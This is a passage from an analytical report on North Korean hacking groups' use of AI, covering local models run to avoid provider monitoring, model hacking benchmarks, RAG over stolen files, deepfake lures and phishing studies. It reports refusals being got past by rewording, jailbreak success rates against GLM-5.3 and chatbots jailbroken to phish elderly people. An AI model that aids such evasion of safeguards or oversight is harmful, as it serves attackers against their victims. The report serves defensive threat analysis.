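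Other shared methods have the same limitation. APT37, a separate North Korean group, has also long used malicious shortcuts. The shortcut-building tool in the operator's logs is free to download, and Genians gives it little weight as evidence. MITRE ATT&CK notes that Kimsuky's operations have overlapped with those of other North Korean groups, so shared methods are better evidence of the attackers' country than of their specific group.

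Fortinet was more cautious than Genians about which group was responsible. VPNCentral's *North Korea-linked hackers hide phishing command traffic inside GitHub* (2026) describes the suspected origin only as North Korean. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Abuse GitHub to Spy on South Korean Firms* reports that the traces fitted Kimsuky, APT37 or Lazarus, and that the "Hangul Document" label was one of the main clues. All three groups have used that label, and anyone else can add it to a shortcut.

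The attribution to Kimsuky specifically depends more on servers. Trellix found the address of a rented server in Seoul in both the phishing emails and the attackers' logs, and identified the server as known Kimsuky infrastructure. For another address in the same cluster, it cites unnamed "trusted sources". The attribution therefore relies on several earlier judgements. The 2026 attacks resemble those of 2025, which used a server that analysts had already attributed to Kimsuky. An error in one of those judgements would carry over into the later ones.

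### What the operator's computer reveals

Clues about the operator matter only if the operator took part in the attacks. The best evidence that the operator did is the trial upload, a file that had the "0956_info" ending and was dated 13 March, two days after the first of the 5 a.m. decoys. The operator also used the Chinese-language version of WPS Office 2019, and the two decoy PDFs had been processed in Chinese WPS too.

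Another link comes from the operator's documents about the token-trading site Pump.fun, including a marketing agreement that the operator opened in WPS. VPNCentral's *Kimsuky hackers use LNK and JSE lures* describes a Kimsuky campaign that used Pump.fun security material as bait for cryptocurrency traders and developers and also relied on GitHub. The operator may have been preparing for that campaign, but the shared theme doesn't prove that anyone sent the operator's files.

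#### Spelling

The operator's spelling is the strongest clue to where they learned to write. The logs had stored Korean typing as the Latin letters on the same keys, and Genians converted it back to Korean. In many words of Chinese origin, North Koreans keep an initial *r* that South Koreans drop or change to *n*. The operator wrote *riryeok* ("history") instead of the South Korean *iryeok*, and *rochul* ("exposure") instead of *nochul*. Search records on the attackers' server also include *riyong* ("use") instead of *iyong*.

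The operator kept these spellings even after deleting and retyping words, so they were habits rather than slips. They also appeared in text meant for a translation tool, which no victim would see. Anyone planting them as a false trail would have had to expect investigators to obtain the keystrokes.

Even so, spelling doesn't establish nationality. The Korean minority in north-eastern China follows similar rules, which Genians doesn't discuss. Another of Genians' examples, *ssaiteu* for *saiteu* ("site"), is weaker evidence because South Koreans sometimes misspell the word that way too. The keyboard layout doesn't establish it either, because it was the South Korean standard, which North Koreans may also use in Korean-language Windows.

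#### "Arirang"

The computer's manufacturer appeared in the logs as "Arirang". Genians knows of no South Korean PC maker with that name, but North Korea has sold tablets and smartphones under it. Arirang is also the title of a folk song that Koreans everywhere know. Genians says the entry does not establish who made the computer or where the operator used it. Users can edit the manufacturer field, most easily on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), and Trellix found that the 2025 attackers worked on virtual machines. The entry adds some support to the spelling evidence but is weak evidence on its own.

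#### Chinese software and Astrill VPN

WPS Office helps connect the operator to the decoys, but it is weak evidence of nationality. Millions of people use it, and the Chinese version, if anything, suggests someone in China. DomainTools also found Chinese-language tools alongside signs of North Korea in the files leaked in 2025.

The operator's computer was also running Astrill VPN, which security firms have repeatedly found in North Korean operations, including those of fake remote workers. But anyone can buy Astrill, and people in China use it to get round internet censorship. Genians accepts that Astrill is not conclusive evidence of a link to North Korea and treats it as background.

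Trellix found more signs of a link to China in the embassy campaign. About 62% of the activity matched China's time zone and 35.5% matched Korea's, mostly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. Activity stopped for three days over the Chinese Qingming festival in April and again from 1 to 5 May, although 1 May is also a holiday in North Korea. Trellix concluded with medium confidence that the operators were in China or culturally Chinese, but still attributed the campaign to Kimsuky.

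### Weighing the clues together

The Chinese word processor, the Astrill subscription and the Chinese working hours likely share one cause, an operator living in China, so they shouldn't count as three independent signs of North Korea. They are still consistent with a North Korean operator, because the country is known to station many of its hackers abroad.

Trellix considered two other explanations, a Chinese group imitating Kimsuky and a joint effort that used Chinese resources for North Korean aims. Imitation seems unlikely given the keystrokes, because the imitators would have had to write Northern Korean in private, correct it without losing the Northern forms, and search for ways to earn foreign currency, just in case someone was watching. It's harder to rule out an ethnic Korean from China working for North Korea, because the spelling and software would look much the same. North Korea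 would still be responsible for the attacks in that case.

That makes North Korea the best explanation by a wide margin, and Kimsuky the most likely group. The targets support this, as Kimsuky has spent years pursuing diplomats and specialists on Korean security. The interest in cryptocurrency is weaker evidence for Kimsuky in particular, since nearly every North Korean group needs money.

However, the language evidence comes from one company, Genians. In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 (2026) considers its findings credible but uncorroborated. Genians published the reconstructed sentences and images of the logs, so any Korean speaker can check the spelling, but checking that the sentences came from the attackers' computer requires the original logs.

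## What do hackers gain by running AI on their own machines?

Running a model locally gives hackers privacy, fewer refusals and a tool that no company can take away. But they usually have to accept a weaker model, because the best ones they can download need hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. For a spying group such as Kimsuky, a local model makes most sense for searching stolen documents, because a provider might recognise the documents and even a small model can help search them. It is less certain that Kimsuky chose local tools to escape monitoring, although much of the press coverage assumed so.

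### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model receives every request and uploaded file, along with the user's email address, payment details and IP address. A VPN hides only the IP address. The provider can search this material for signs of abuse, have the model refuse certain requests, close accounts and publish what it finds.

Much of what the public knows about North Korean use of AI comes from such disclosures. cyberwarrior76 lists six between February 2024 and March 2026, and five of them came from companies that run AI services:

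- In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published the first confirmed account of state hackers using LLMs. Kimsuky had used them to draft phishing messages, read up on known software flaws and fix scripts.
- In February 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts tied to two North Korean groups, Velvet Chollima (a name that covers at least part of Kimsuky) and Stardust Chollima. They had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for guessing remote-desktop passwords and to work with freely available remote-access programs.
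- In August 2025, Anthropic described North Koreans using its Claude models to get and keep programming jobs.
- In early 2026, Google reported a North Korean group researching targets with Gemini, and Microsoft reported disrupting thousands of accounts tied to fake remote workers, though these were not necessarily AI accounts.

The sixth came from Genians, which found in 2025 that Kimsuky had used ChatGPT to forge a South Korean military identity card.

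AI providers can see attackers preparing, which victims rarely can. OpenAI saw people trying to get the password-guessing tool to work, while a company under attack sees the finished tool. But each provider sees only its own service, and all four AI companies on the list are American, so the list doesn't show how much North Koreans use hosted Chinese models.

Hackers can get around refusals and bans. Kimsuky got its forged identity card by rewording a request that ChatGPT had refused. cyberwarrior76 says that hackers open new accounts faster than companies close them, and that requests sent by a program can look the same as an ordinary software developer's. The operator in the Genians logs was still using ChatGPT about two years after OpenAI first exposed Kimsuky's accounts.

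### What disappears, and what it costs

With a local model, no provider has a log to search or an account to close. The user can also keep a model that does what they want, while a hosted one may change overnight or start refusing requests.

Running a model locally keeps conversations from the provider, but some of these programs save them on the user's own disk, where investigators who reach the machine can find them. Genians learned about both the local tools and the ChatGPT question from Kimsuky's own machines.

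Running a local model also takes work. Someone has to choose a model that fits the hardware, connect it to other software and replace it when a better one comes out. A customer of a hosted service gets all this for a monthly fee.

As a middle option, hackers can rent a server with graphics processors and run an open-weight model there. The rental company then knows who is paying, or at least the name they gave, but doesn't normally read their requests to the model. Hackers can also use an open-weight model through its developer's website without needing their own hardware, but then the developer sees every request.

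### How much memory a model needs

The main limit on a local model is memory, because the computer has to hold all the parameters at once to run the model at a reasonable speed. The amount depends on the number of parameters and on how many bits (ones and zeros) the computer uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and users commonly shrink them to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed by three quarters but makes the answers slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes.

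| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Medium | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each, or one 48 GB workstation card |
| Very large | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eighteen data-centre processors with 80 GB each, or one server with eight of the newest |

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, is the largest in the table. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that K3's successor is built on the same base, so it needs about as much memory. The table's figures cover only the parameters. The computer also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can add many gigabytes with long documents.

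A model can also run in a computer's ordinary memory, without a graphics processor, but slowly. A typical medium model has to read all 35 GB to produce each fragment of a word. If the memory delivers 50 GB a second, which is plausible for a modest server, each fragment takes 0.7 seconds and a 500-word answer (about 700 fragments) takes around eight minutes. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second would need about 25 seconds for the same answer. The small model would take about a minute on the modest server, which is tolerable for a question about a stolen file but slow for writing software.

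Kimi K3 and many other very large models use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text, which makes them faster than their size suggests. They still need enough memory to hold nearly all their parameters, because the next fragment may require different ones.

Any hacking group could therefore run a small model, and most could run a medium one. North Korea could afford the hardware for a very large one, since it stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, by an estimate cyberwarrior76 cites. But sanctions would make that hardware hard to buy openly, and a single espionage team that steals cryptocurrency to pay for its servers may not have enough money. Renting avoids both problems if the rental company doesn't look closely at its customer.

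### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many tests. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

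The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the average gap is more informative than the gap on any single date. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. Its 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 550 GB at 4 bits each.

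Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found them 4 to 6 months behind on tests whose questions anyone can read, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

The gap may hardly matter for everyday work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by how long a task each kind of model can handle, and concludes that either kind is good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Writing a phishing email or fixing a short script takes far less than that.

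But these figures describe models that need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. A model that fits on a laptop is much further behind, and Genians published no evidence that Kimsuky had the hardware for anything larger. A local model on a modest server may therefore be more than three months behind ChatGPT.

### How they score on hacking tests

A model can do well on general tests and still be poor at hacking. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, asks the model to write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, for 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress, but it never reached the most serious stage, running code of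 the attacker's choice on the target. The leading American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the second test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

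The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training it on answers from an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. The theory fits the scores but depends on an accusation that the test results can't confirm.

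Three weeks after the institutes published their results, the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, a much stronger hacking model. Its ExploitBench score appears below with those of earlier models. That score comes from *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), and the average for the American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

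| Model | Open weights? | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 24% | The two institutes |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32% | The two institutes |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | Zhipu |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | No | 76.2% on average | The two institutes |

Zhipu may have run the test differently, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable, but other testers also found a large improvement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but none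 of them worked on Anthropic's protected models.

Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits if customers think open-weight rivals are dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues note that the American government institute also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 worked out flaws in Firefox from the code of security fixes, which browser developers often publish before the update reaches users. The model wrote working exploits for six releases at a cost of about $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once.

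GLM-5.3 is less reliable in multi-stage attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on a test of this kind.

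Models with high scores have not yet caused any known disasters. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is only modestly reassuring, because a month is a short time and investigators would have trouble tracing an attack to a local model.

Writing exploits also matters less to Kimsuky than to many other groups. In the 2026 campaign, victims started the infection by opening a disguised shortcut, so the attackers didn't need to break into a browser.

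### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can't recall downloaded models, so the best time to limit misuse is before release. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the text the model learned from and the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general programming. It said it wanted to avoid pushing "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

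*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model.

The cuts therefore worked, but only a little. Without them, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, and they removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Programming and writing exploits require many of the same skills, so a developer that keeps the programming data will also keep much of the hacking ability. An attacker who wanted the full 90.5% could also get most of that performance by using the DeepSeek model instead.

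Someone with the weights could try to restore the missing skills by training the model further on hacking material. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this takes expertise and far more hardware than running it. Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained or adapted any model, so the group described in the August report probably could not undo Moonshot's cuts. But the cuts would make little difference to its usual work, which involves phishing and short scripts.

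### Did Kimsuky go local to avoid monitoring?

The Next Web presented avoiding monitoring as Kimsuky's whole strategy, and cyberwarrior76 calls the local tools a "direct, rational response" to account bans. Genians makes the weaker claim that local models are attractive to state hackers because they keep conversations away from outside companies. That is a good reason for a group to want them, but Genians quotes no message or note in which the operator explains the choice.

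The operator's behaviour doesn't fit the theory well. The operator put both the Microsoft Defender question and the request about wallet details through Google Translate, then sent the Defender question to ChatGPT. Someone determined to hide such work from American companies would probably not have entered either into their services. The software also suggests a mix of local and hosted models, since Msty and some of the programming packages work with both.

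A more modest version of the theory is that Kimsuky used local models for stolen files and hosted models for general questions. This would make sense because a stolen mailbox could identify the victim, while a question about Windows reveals little. The GPT4All document database is consistent with this, but Genians didn't say what it contained. The wallet request is also inconclusive, because the operator may have translated it into English either for ChatGPT or for a small local model that handled English better than Korean.

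A better test of whether bans drove Kimsuky to local models would be whether it installed them after a ban, but Genians gave no installation dates. cyberwarrior76 points out that the Kimsuky files leaked in 2025 contained almost nothing about AI and cautiously infers that the group took it up quickly in 2026. If so, Kimsuky may have started using hosted and local AI at about the same time rather than switching from hosted to local.

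Running a model locally also has more ordinary advantages, starting with free software. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in North Korea or China, so using it there requires a VPN and an account that could be closed in the middle of a job. Programmers building AI into a tool may also find it easier to experiment when requests cost nothing. Avoiding monitoring was probably one of Kimsuky's motives, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one.

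### Searching a stolen archive

Genians expects RAG to save hackers much of the reading after a large theft. If hackers copied 100,000 emails averaging 400 words each from a ministry, they would have 40 million words to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take one person about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

A RAG program would split the emails into about 133,000 passages of 300 words. If it stores each passage's vector as 768 four-byte numbers, a common arrangement, the index takes about 410 megabytes and fits easily on a laptop. When the analyst asks a question, the program might return the ten closest passages, or 3,000 words, which a person can read in 12 minutes.

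Most of the time savings come from the search, which runs before the LLM writes anything. Keyword search also saves time, but a search by meaning can find an email about "restrictive measures" when the analyst asks about sanctions.

Hackers give up the least capability when they use a local model for document search. The retrieved passages supply the facts, so the LLM doesn't have to know much, and a 4 GB model may be good enough. A hosted model would also be riskiest for this task, because hackers would have to send stolen text to a company that might recognise it and warn the victim.

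cyberwarrior76 goes further and calls RAG on stolen material an "operational" technique, citing the GPT4All database and the wallet request. But the database was on a server and the request was in logs from the operator's computer, and nothing published connects them.

RAG would be a poor way to carry out the wallet request, which called for a thorough check, because a RAG program returns only the few passages closest to the query. If 400 emails contained login details and it returned ten, it would miss the other 390. An ordinary program that scans every file for passwords or email addresses would do better, and hackers have used such programs for years.

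Questions that depend on several emails are also harder to answer. If the search has a 90% chance of finding each passage and the answer requires three, the chance of finding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Splitting the emails into passages also makes the LLM more likely to misread them, because "he has agreed to the second option" means little if the name and the options are in other passages.

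File formats are another obstacle. South Korean officials write many documents in the Hangul word processor, and GPT4All's document search may not be able to read those files. Scanned pages need text recognition first. Any mistakes in the conversion end up in the index.

The analyst also has to know what to ask. Reading a whole mailbox may turn up a secret meeting that nobody suspected, but a search only finds what the analyst asks about. The analyst can catch a wrong summary by opening the original email, but can't easily tell when the search has missed an important one.

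## How does AI help them deceive their targets?

AI saves North Korean hackers work at every step, from finding someone to approach to keeping the conversation going. The evidence is strongest for research and writing, because Google could see what two of the groups asked its Gemini models. Claims about invented companies, mass-produced documents and faked video depend more on inference. In experiments, AI-written phishing emails now work about as well as emails written by skilled people. Groups that already wrote good lures therefore mainly gain speed and the ability to work in languages they write badly.

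John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in The Record's *Nation-state hackers using Gemini for malicious campaigns* that North Korea and Iran were among the first to use AI to improve their social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than machines.

### Choosing and researching a target

A hacker who wants to pose convincingly as a recruiter to an engineer needs to know what the engineer does, what such jobs are called and what they pay. Most of this information is public, but it is scattered across company websites, job advertisements and social media, so collecting it by hand is slow.

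A North Korean group that Google calls UNC2970 has long targeted the defence industry, and its members usually pose as corporate recruiters. In late 2025, they used Gemini to look up major defence and cybersecurity companies, specific technical jobs and salaries, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February.

Google saw the requests, so there is little doubt about what the group asked. The group's purpose is an inference, though a reasonable one given its habits. Google acknowledges that such questions look much like routine professional research, and a real recruiter might ask all of them. Google closed the accounts involved but did not describe any phishing campaign that used the answers.

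The same Google report describes a more complete case, involving a group that Google has not tied to any country. The group used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and login details, and soon afterwards Google saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. Nothing comparable has been made public about UNC2970.

The May edition of the same series, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes other hackers asking AI for the internal hierarchies of large companies, especially their finance, security and personnel departments. One hacker asked the AI to find the exact make and model of a target's computer and photographs of the target using it. Google does not say who these hackers were, so the examples show what is possible but are not evidence of what North Korea has done.

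Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes AI drafting and translating lures while human operators still choose the targets. The model's mistakes so far as targeting goes therefore do the attackers little harm, because an operator who knows the field can discard a wrong job title, and a bad approach usually leads to nothing worse than an unanswered email.

### Inventing an employer

A fake recruiter needs an employer that looks real in a quick search. The employer needs a website, a few staff with believable careers, and someone who can answer questions about the business.

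In June 2026, Jade Sleet, a group that steals cryptocurrency, posed as recruiters for three invented companies within one week. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), published on 29 October, reports the case, and IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes it in detail. The first company supposedly used AI to analyse blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. Between 8 and 12 June, its fake recruiters approached people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. The group then did the same with two more companies, each with its own web domains, social media profiles and knowledge of its industry.

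Microsoft observed the companies and the approaches, but it inferred that the group used generative AI from how fast and how widely the group worked. IntelFusions mentions no prompts, and no leftover text of the kind that revealed AI use in some of Kimsuky's decoys in August.

The speed suggests AI use, but a team could also have prepared all three companies over several months and launched them in the same week, or copied one website and changed the names. Knowing when the domains were registered and the profiles opened would help settle this, but IntelFusions doesn't give those dates. The specialist knowledge is harder to explain without AI, because a template doesn't help a recruiter discuss an unfamiliar industry. Even so, Jade Sleet has worked around cryptocurrency for years and would have needed little help with a blockchain company.

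Google saw the Iranian state group APT42 give Gemini a target's biography and ask for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. If Jade Sleet made a similar request, only the company that ran the model would have direct evidence of it. Microsoft also found Diamond Sleet inventing telecom companies and matching personas. North Koreans also build false identities to get hired, but in those cases the target is the employer.

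### Writing the message

Spelling mistakes and odd phrasing used to give many phishing emails away. Google says hackers can now largely remove these signs and can match the tone of a particular organisation. CyberScoop's coverage of Microsoft's March research describes North Korean lures that imitate a company's internal messages with native fluency.

In the clearest North Korean example, UNC1069, a group of cryptocurrency thieves that Google now calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, used Gemini to write work-related excuses in Spanish and requests to reschedule meetings. The group also used it to produce lure material about cryptocurrency, and tried to write fake software-update instructions that would trick people into giving up their logins. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported this in November, after Google closed the account.

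The excuses for rescheduling meetings suggest that the group was using AI in the middle of conversations, since the targets would already have been expecting to meet. A clumsy reply at that stage can undo weeks of work. Google calls this kind of attack "rapport-building phishing". It saw the Spanish text but didn't report who received it or whether anyone fell for it.

Hackers have had Google Translate for two decades, and the operator in the Genians logs still used it in 2026. A language model gives them more control over how a message sounds, for example by making an apology more formal or keeping a persona's style consistent across messages. It can also explain idioms in the target's replies. A hacker who reads no Spanish can keep up a conversation this way, though they can't easily check what they are sending.

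North Koreans need less help with South Korean targets because they share a language. But the Northern spellings in the operator's keystrokes, such as *riryeok* for *iryeok*, would stand out in an email to a ministry in Seoul. A model could correct them in seconds, which would make the lure more convincing and remove one of the best clues to who wrote it. No group in the cases here is known to have used AI for this.

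### Producing documents

Onyx Sleet, a group known for espionage and ransomware, produced lures on a much larger scale. Microsoft found more than 100 PDFs with details specific to each target, which the group had created in August and September 2026 for a phishing campaign against South Korean users. According to IntelFusions, the files' metadata (stored information about when and how each file was made) showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft considers it "highly likely" that an AI platform generated them.

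The timing shows that nobody wrote these documents one by one, but it doesn't show whether the hackers used AI or a mail merge, which inserts names and figures from a spreadsheet into a fixed letter. A mail merge can also produce dozens of PDFs in minutes, with details specific to each target if someone has collected them.

A better test would compare the wording. If 30 documents differ only in names and amounts, a template explains them well, but if they word the same request in 30 different ways, a language model is a much more likely source. Microsoft may have made this comparison, but IntelFusions mentions only the details and the timing. The four August decoys are stronger evidence of AI use because Kimsuky left the name of an AI coding agent in them.

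Microsoft adds that lures are harder to block when attackers can make new ones quickly. Security software often recognises a known malicious file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a simple script that inserts a new name is enough to evade this check. AI helps more against software that looks for similar wording, because it can rewrite the whole text each time.

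#### The forged military ID

In September 2025, Genians described the best-known AI-made document in these campaigns, a South Korean military identity card forged by Kimsuky. The attackers had used it that July in emails that appeared to come from a defence institution and were about issuing ID cards to military officials. A malicious file that came with the emails infected the recipient's computer.

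Genians thought AI was involved because the image file's metadata pointed to ChatGPT, and a program for detecting deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio made with AI) rated the picture as 98% likely to be one. The metadata is the better evidence, because a detector's score depends on the images its makers tested it on and isn't the chance that this card was fake.

Genians concluded that the attackers got past ChatGPT's refusal by presenting the request as something harmless. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Genians did not have a record of the conversation.

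The card probably added little to the attack. Image-editing software could produce a passable forgery long before ChatGPT, and a victim looking at a small picture on a screen can't feel the plastic or check a hologram. AI made the forgery quicker to produce and possible for someone with no design skills.

### Imitating a face or voice

The most detailed account of a suspected deepfake comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which investigated a break-in at a financial technology company. Inman and Hernandez (2026), in *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*, describe how UNC1069 deceived the victim:

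1. The hackers took over the Telegram account of an executive at a cryptocurrency company, and used it to contact the victim.
2. After building up some trust, they sent a link for booking a 30-minute meeting.
3. The meeting link led to a copy of Zoom on the hackers' own server.
4. There the victim saw a video of the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company, which appeared to be a deepfake.
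5. The call seemed to have a sound problem, and the page offered commands that would supposedly fix it. One of them started the infection.

The last step is a trick called ClickFix, in which the attacker gets the victim to run the malicious command themselves. The hackers used it to install seven kinds of malware on one person's Mac.

Most of this account is well supported, because Mandiant recovered the fake Zoom page and traces of the malware. But the description of the video comes from the victim, and the investigators found no forensic evidence that could confirm the use of AI. They noted that it resembled an earlier case in which deepfakes were "also allegedly used".

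Hackers can also fake a video call by playing recordings of real people, which is simpler than making deepfakes. *Crypto wasted* (2025), by the security firm Kaspersky, describes fake meetings run by BlueNoroff, a name for hackers who overlap with UNC1069. The hackers played videos they had secretly recorded through earlier victims' webcams, and the new victims believed they were seeing live video or deepfakes. Someone who sees a slightly unnatural video for a minute or two can't reliably tell a deepfake from an old recording, so the victim in Mandiant's case may have mistaken a recording for a deepfake.

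The sound problem would have helped the hackers with either kind of video. It gave the victim a reason to run the commands, and it may also have let the hackers avoid imitating the executive's voice or answering questions.

The general claim that this group uses AI on images has better support. In its November 2025 report, Google said it had seen the group use deepfake images and video of people in the cryptocurrency industry to spread malware called BIGMACHO. The group told targets to install what looked like a Zoom component. Google did not explain how it recognised the deepfakes. Inman and Hernandez also cite Kaspersky's finding that BlueNoroff had altered images with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

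The evidence for Kimsuky is weaker. IntelFusions says that Microsoft reported "possible" AI-generated voice and video from Emerald Sleet, Microsoft's name for Kimsuky, but gives no date, target or example. Microsoft also put Emerald Sleet at a lower stage of AI adoption than the other seven North Korean groups it ranked, so the group at the centre of the August warning may be the least advanced of them in using AI.

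Much of the deception in Mandiant's case did not need AI. The first message came from the real account of someone in the industry, which is more persuasive than a video of a stranger. The malware then copied the victim's Telegram data, browser data and notes. Inman and Hernandez believe the hackers wanted this data both to steal cryptocurrency and to use the victim's identity to deceive more people.

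### Does AI-written phishing work better?

AsiaOne reported in August that the software Kimsuky had collected could help produce "more convincing" phishing. Researchers can test whether AI-written messages are more convincing by sending different emails to similar groups of people and counting how many click the link.

In 2023, IBM's security researchers sent phishing emails to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. Half received an email written by ChatGPT and half one written by IBM's own specialists. The AI email got clicks from 11% of recipients and the human one from 14%. With about 800 people in each group, chance could explain the gap. ChatGPT needed five prompts and five minutes to produce its email, while the specialists usually took about 16 hours.

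By late 2024, AI had matched human experts in a more demanding test. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information about each person, wrote a personal email and sent it. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got clicks from 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked and improved got clicks from 56%. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers, and wrong for 4%.

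The groups averaged only 25 people, so each result has a wide margin of error. For a click rate *p* in a group of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 25, the margin of error is about 0.20, or 20 percentage points either way. The advantage over generic emails is too large to be luck. But the experiment can't show that AI and the experts were equally good, because it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 points. The two points that human editing seemed to add are equivalent to half a participant in a group of 25.

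Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) repeated the 54% and 12% figures as a sign that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective. That comparison is misleading for Kimsuky, because the 12% is for generic emails. The experts' personalized emails did as well as the AI's.

Hoxhunt, a Finnish company that sells phishing training and sends simulated attacks to its customers' staff, made a larger but less independent comparison. It found its AI system 31% less effective than its human testers in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024, and 24% more effective in March 2025. These are relative differences, so a 24% advantage would raise a click rate from 10% to 12.4%. Hoxhunt benefits if companies worry about AI phishing, but it had also published the earlier results, in which the human testers did better.

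*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested phishing emails written by commercial chatbots on 108 senior volunteers, and 11% fell for them. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI phishing can work on this group, but not that it works better than human-written phishing.

| Experiment | People | AI-written | Written by skilled people |
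|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | About 1,600 employees | 11% | 14% |
| Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024 | 101 volunteers | 54% | 54% |
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Customers' staff | 24% more effective than people | – |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 older volunteers | 11% | Not tested |

Within each row, the trend favours AI, but percentages from different rows aren't comparable because the emails and readers differed too much. The results come from models of 2023 to 2025. Today's models are much stronger, so the results may understate how much AI could help a hacker now.

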